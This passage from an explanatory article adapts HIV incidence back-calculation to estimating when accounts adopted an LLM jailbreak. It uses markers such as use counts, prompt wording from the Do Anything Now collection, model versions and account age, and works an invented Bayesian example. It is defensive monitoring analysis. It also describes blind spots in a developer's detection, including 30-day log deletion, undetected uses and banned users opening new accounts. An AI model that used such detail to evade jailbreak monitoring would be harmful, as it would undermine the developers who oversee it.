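$$L\propto\prod_t e^{-\mu^H_t}(\mu^H_t)^{y^H_t}\;e^{-\mu^A_t}(\mu^A_t)^{y^A_t}\;\prod_{k=1}^{4}\left(\frac{\mu_{k,t}}{\mu^H_t}\right)^{c_{k,t}}$$

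Here $\mu^H_t$ is the sum of the four $\mu_{k,t}$, and $c_{k,t}$ is the number of people whose CD4 count at diagnosis put them in stage $k$. Some patients have no recorded count, so the model assumes that patients with a count are representative of those without one.

An invented example shows why the stages help. Suppose 100 people become infected each quarter, and every undiagnosed person has a 5% chance of diagnosis per quarter. The quarterly progression probabilities are Brizzi's for this model: 9.8%, 11.5%, 11.6% and 14.8%. The table shows what happens if testing or infections then double.

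| Stage at diagnosis | Diagnoses per quarter before the change | First quarter after testing doubles | One year after infections double |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD4 of 500 or more | 35 | 70 | 51 |
| 350 to 499 | 20 | 41 | 23 |
| 200 to 349 | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| Below 200 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| AIDS | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 176 | 119 |

More testing doubles the diagnoses in all four HIV stages at once, while more infections mainly raise first-stage diagnoses because the new cases have not had time to progress.

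Even with the stages, the model needs smoothing, so it assumes that infections and diagnosis probabilities change gradually. This is because each quarter has five unknown numbers (the new infections and four diagnosis probabilities) and at most five counts to estimate them from.

### Results for England and Wales

Birrell, Gill and colleagues (2013), in *HIV incidence in men who have sex with men in England*, applied the model to a decade in which testing expanded. The number of these men tested each year at sexual health clinics rose from 16,000 in 2001 to 59,300 in 2010. New diagnoses rose by about half, from 1,640 to about 2,500 a year, but because more men were being tested, that rise may overstate the growth of the epidemic.

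The model instead estimated 2,300 to 2,500 infections a year from 2006 to 2010, with no significant difference between any two years of the decade. The mean time from infection to diagnosis fell from 4.0 to 3.2 years (95% credible interval 2.6 to 3.8). The number of men with undiagnosed HIV was 7,370 at the start of 2001, peaked at 9,140 in early 2005, and was 7,690 at the end of 2010. The interval for the last figure was 5,460 to 10,580, so the estimate for the recent past remained uncertain.

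Estimates for the most recent years can change a lot as later data arrive. Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence*, fitted a yearly version of the model to data ending in successive years. For both 2012 and 2013, the estimate was about 4,000 infections when the data ended in that year. With data up to 2015, both estimates fell to about 2,500. In simulations where diagnosis improved in the last three years, the yearly model tended to show a false rise in infections. Estimates from a quarterly version, in which the chance of diagnosis also depended on age, changed much less as data were added.

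With enough later data, the method can correct the date of a peak. New diagnoses in England peaked in 2014, but Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking elimination of HIV transmission in men who have sex with men*, gave about an 80% probability that infections had peaked in 2012 or 2013. A peak in those years would mean that infections began to fall before preventive drugs came into wide use.

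### What the stages leave unknown

The model estimates the chance of diagnosis from the data, but it takes the speed of progression from studies of people whose infection dates researchers knew fairly well. Sun and colleagues list this dependence on those studies among the model's main weaknesses.

In the example with 100 infections a quarter, the mean time to diagnosis before any change is 3.9 years. If the disease really progresses at half the assumed speed, a diagnosis probability of about 2.6% a quarter, instead of 5%, would produce almost exactly the same number of diagnoses in every stage, but the mean time to diagnosis would be about 7.5 years. The stages show how fast diagnosis is compared with progression, so if the progression rates are wrong, the estimated dates will be too.

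Using CD4 counts is still better than assuming the whole delay from infection to diagnosis. An untreated person's CD4 count falls at the same rate however much testing clinics do, so researchers can reuse the progression rates after testing changes. Ideally, a marker for jailbreak use would likewise still indicate the time since adoption after the developer replaces its detector.

### Tests for recent infection

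Some laboratory tests can identify people who caught HIV within the past few months. One looks for a viral protein that is detectable for about 22 days before antibodies appear. Others measure how mature the antibodies are, and typically classify an infection as recent for four to six months. If a survey finds $n$ recent infections and $N$ people without HIV, and an infection counts as recent for a period $T$ on average, the rate of new infections is approximately

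$$I=\frac{n}{N\,T}$$

For example, 60 recent infections, 9,000 uninfected people and a period of 156 days give a rate of 1.6% a year, and the calculation doesn't require an incubation distribution.

Some old infections look recent, which makes the estimated rate too high. If the same survey included 1,000 people with long-standing HIV and the test misclassified 2% of them, 20 of the 60 "recent" infections would be old, and the true rate would be 1.0%. *HIV incidence among sexual health clinic attendees in England* suggests that an earlier estimate of 2.45% for men who have sex with men was probably too high, partly for this reason.

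A recent infection can also look old, because the CD4 count drops sharply in the first weeks and then recovers before its slow decline. The UK's health agency, UKHSA, therefore classes a diagnosis as late if the CD4 count is below 350, unless there is evidence of recent infection. Using either marker alone would misclassify some patients.

These tests are most useful for the recent period, where back-calculation is least reliable. In *Is back-projection methodology still relevant for estimating HIV incidence*, Mallitt, Wilson and colleagues (2012) conclude that back-calculation alone reliably estimates past incidence but not current incidence, and recommend that health authorities prioritize collecting data on recent infections.

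### Candidate markers for jailbreak use

Jansson, Kerr and colleagues (2016) convert each person's CD4 count into a distribution of likely infection times, and combine these to estimate how infections changed over time. A developer could do the same for accounts if it had a substitute for the CD4 count. At least four candidates exist, but none is as regular as the decline in CD4 cells.

**Number of earlier uses.** An account that has used the jailbreak 240 times, at about two uses a day, probably adopted it around 120 days ago. But at eight uses a day, it would have reached the same total in a month. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days won't see the total. It will find about 60 uses for any account that averages two a day, whether the account started five weeks or a year ago. The logs then work more like a test for recent infection, separating accounts that started in the past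 30 days from those that started earlier. Long gaps between uses can again make an old adopter look new.

Treating the number of uses as a series of stages, like the CD4 ranges, would help to estimate the chance that each use leads to detection, but to convert uses into days, the developer would still need to know how often people use the jailbreak. If each use has a 5% chance of leading to detection and nobody stops, the developer will catch 23% of accounts within their first five uses, whether people use the jailbreak twice a day or twice a month. The developer could keep a running total of uses and the average gap between them after deleting the conversations, although the total would miss any use that its detector could not recognise.

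**Variant of the prompt.** People edit jailbreaks as they pass them on, so an account with an early wording is more likely to be an early adopter. The link is weak because old versions stay online. The largest groups of prompts in the *Do Anything Now* collection circulated for months, so a newcomer could easily copy an old text and seem to have adopted the jailbreak earlier than it did. An early adopter that switches to a newer version would seem to have adopted it later than it did, because a new wording shows only that the account began using that wording after someone wrote it.

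**Model versions.** If an account used the jailbreak on a model that the developer withdrew on 15 April, it must have adopted the jailbreak by then. Use on a model released on 15 April is much less informative, because the person may have already used the jailbreak on an older model. The developer needs evidence that the account used the jailbreak on that version. Long after the conversations are gone, billing records may still show which models a customer used, but they do not show what the customer asked.

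A jailbreak cannot be used on an account before the account exists, so the account's age is an upper limit on the time since adoption. Brizzi notes that a patient's age similarly limits the time since HIV infection. An account's age is a useful limit if it was created last week, but almost useless if it was created three years ago. If someone creates an account to use the jailbreak, its age will be close to the time since adoption. But if that person is a banned user starting again, its age shows only when they began using the technique on the new account, and they may have adopted it earlier.

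To use any of these markers, the developer needs a group of accounts with known adoption dates, just as the CD4 model needed patients with known infection dates. For markers of adoption several months ago, the developer needs to keep dated records from old jailbreaks.

### An invented example with two markers

Suppose a sweep on 31 May finds 300 accounts using a jailbreak. The stored traffic begins on 1 May, and all 300 were already using the jailbreak by then. The jailbreak depends on a feature that the developer introduced on 1 March, so each account must have adopted the jailbreak in March or April. The detection dates give no evidence for one month over the other.

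The developer looks at two markers. One is whether the account uses the original wording or a revised version that appeared in early April. The other is whether someone created the account before April. From earlier jailbreaks, the developer assumes that:

- 80% of March adopters still use the original wording, and the others have switched
- 30% of April adopters copied the original wording
- all March adopters have accounts from before April, as they must
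- 70% of April adopters also have accounts from before April

If the markers are independent among accounts that adopted in the same month, their probabilities can be multiplied. A March adopter has an older account and the original wording with probability $1\times0.8=0.80$, and an April adopter with probability $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that such an account adopted in March:

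$$\frac{0.5\times0.80}{0.5\times0.80+0.5\times0.21}=0.79$$

The other combinations work the same way.

| Wording | Account created | Probability if adopted in March | Probability if adopted in April | Resulting probability of March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before April | 0.80 | 0.21 | 79% |
| Revised | Before April | 0.20 | 0.49 | 29% |
| Original | In April | 0 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Revised | In April | 0 | 0.21 | 0% |

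The third row is the copied old variant. The wording alone would suggest March, but the account did not exist then.

Even starting odds can be wrong even if equal numbers adopted the jailbreak in March and April. If routine monitoring had been catching 1% of undetected users a day, more of the March adopters would have been caught before the sweep. For an account found on 31 May, the starting probability of March adoption would then be 42% rather than 50%, and the 79% in the first row would fall to 74%. Birrell and colleagues make the same point about CD4 counts, where estimates that ignore the chance of earlier diagnosis tend to make infections look older than they are.

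### Recovering dates from a single day of detections

The markers are more useful for the whole group than for one account. Suppose the 300 accounts divide into 152, 103, 14 and 31, in the order of the table. From the detection dates alone, any number from 0 to 300 could have adopted the jailbreak in March. With the markers, the best estimate is half, and the 95% confidence interval is 41% to 59%. This gives the developer a rough two-month adoption curve for accounts it detected on the same day.

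That interval doesn't account for error in the assumed percentages. If April adopters copied the original wording 50% of the time instead of the assumed 30%, the best estimate for March would fall to 40%. If wording were the only marker, the same error would lower the estimate from about 50% to 18%.

The 45 accounts created in April partly test this assumption, because their users must have adopted the jailbreak that month. Of these accounts, 14 (31%) use the original wording, which is close to the assumed 30%, but with so few accounts the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 46%. People with new accounts may also find their prompts in different places from people with older accounts. The two markers might not be independent, in which case multiplying their probabilities would overstate the evidence.

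The emergence date depends on whether anyone adopted the jailbreak in March. If nobody did, about 63 of the 300 accounts would still be older accounts with the original wording, because 21% of April adopters fit that description. A count of 152 is far above that, so under these assumptions some adoption in March is almost certain. But if the count were 70, the developer would have no good reason to move the emergence date from April to March, because chance alone would produce a count at least that high about 18% of the time.
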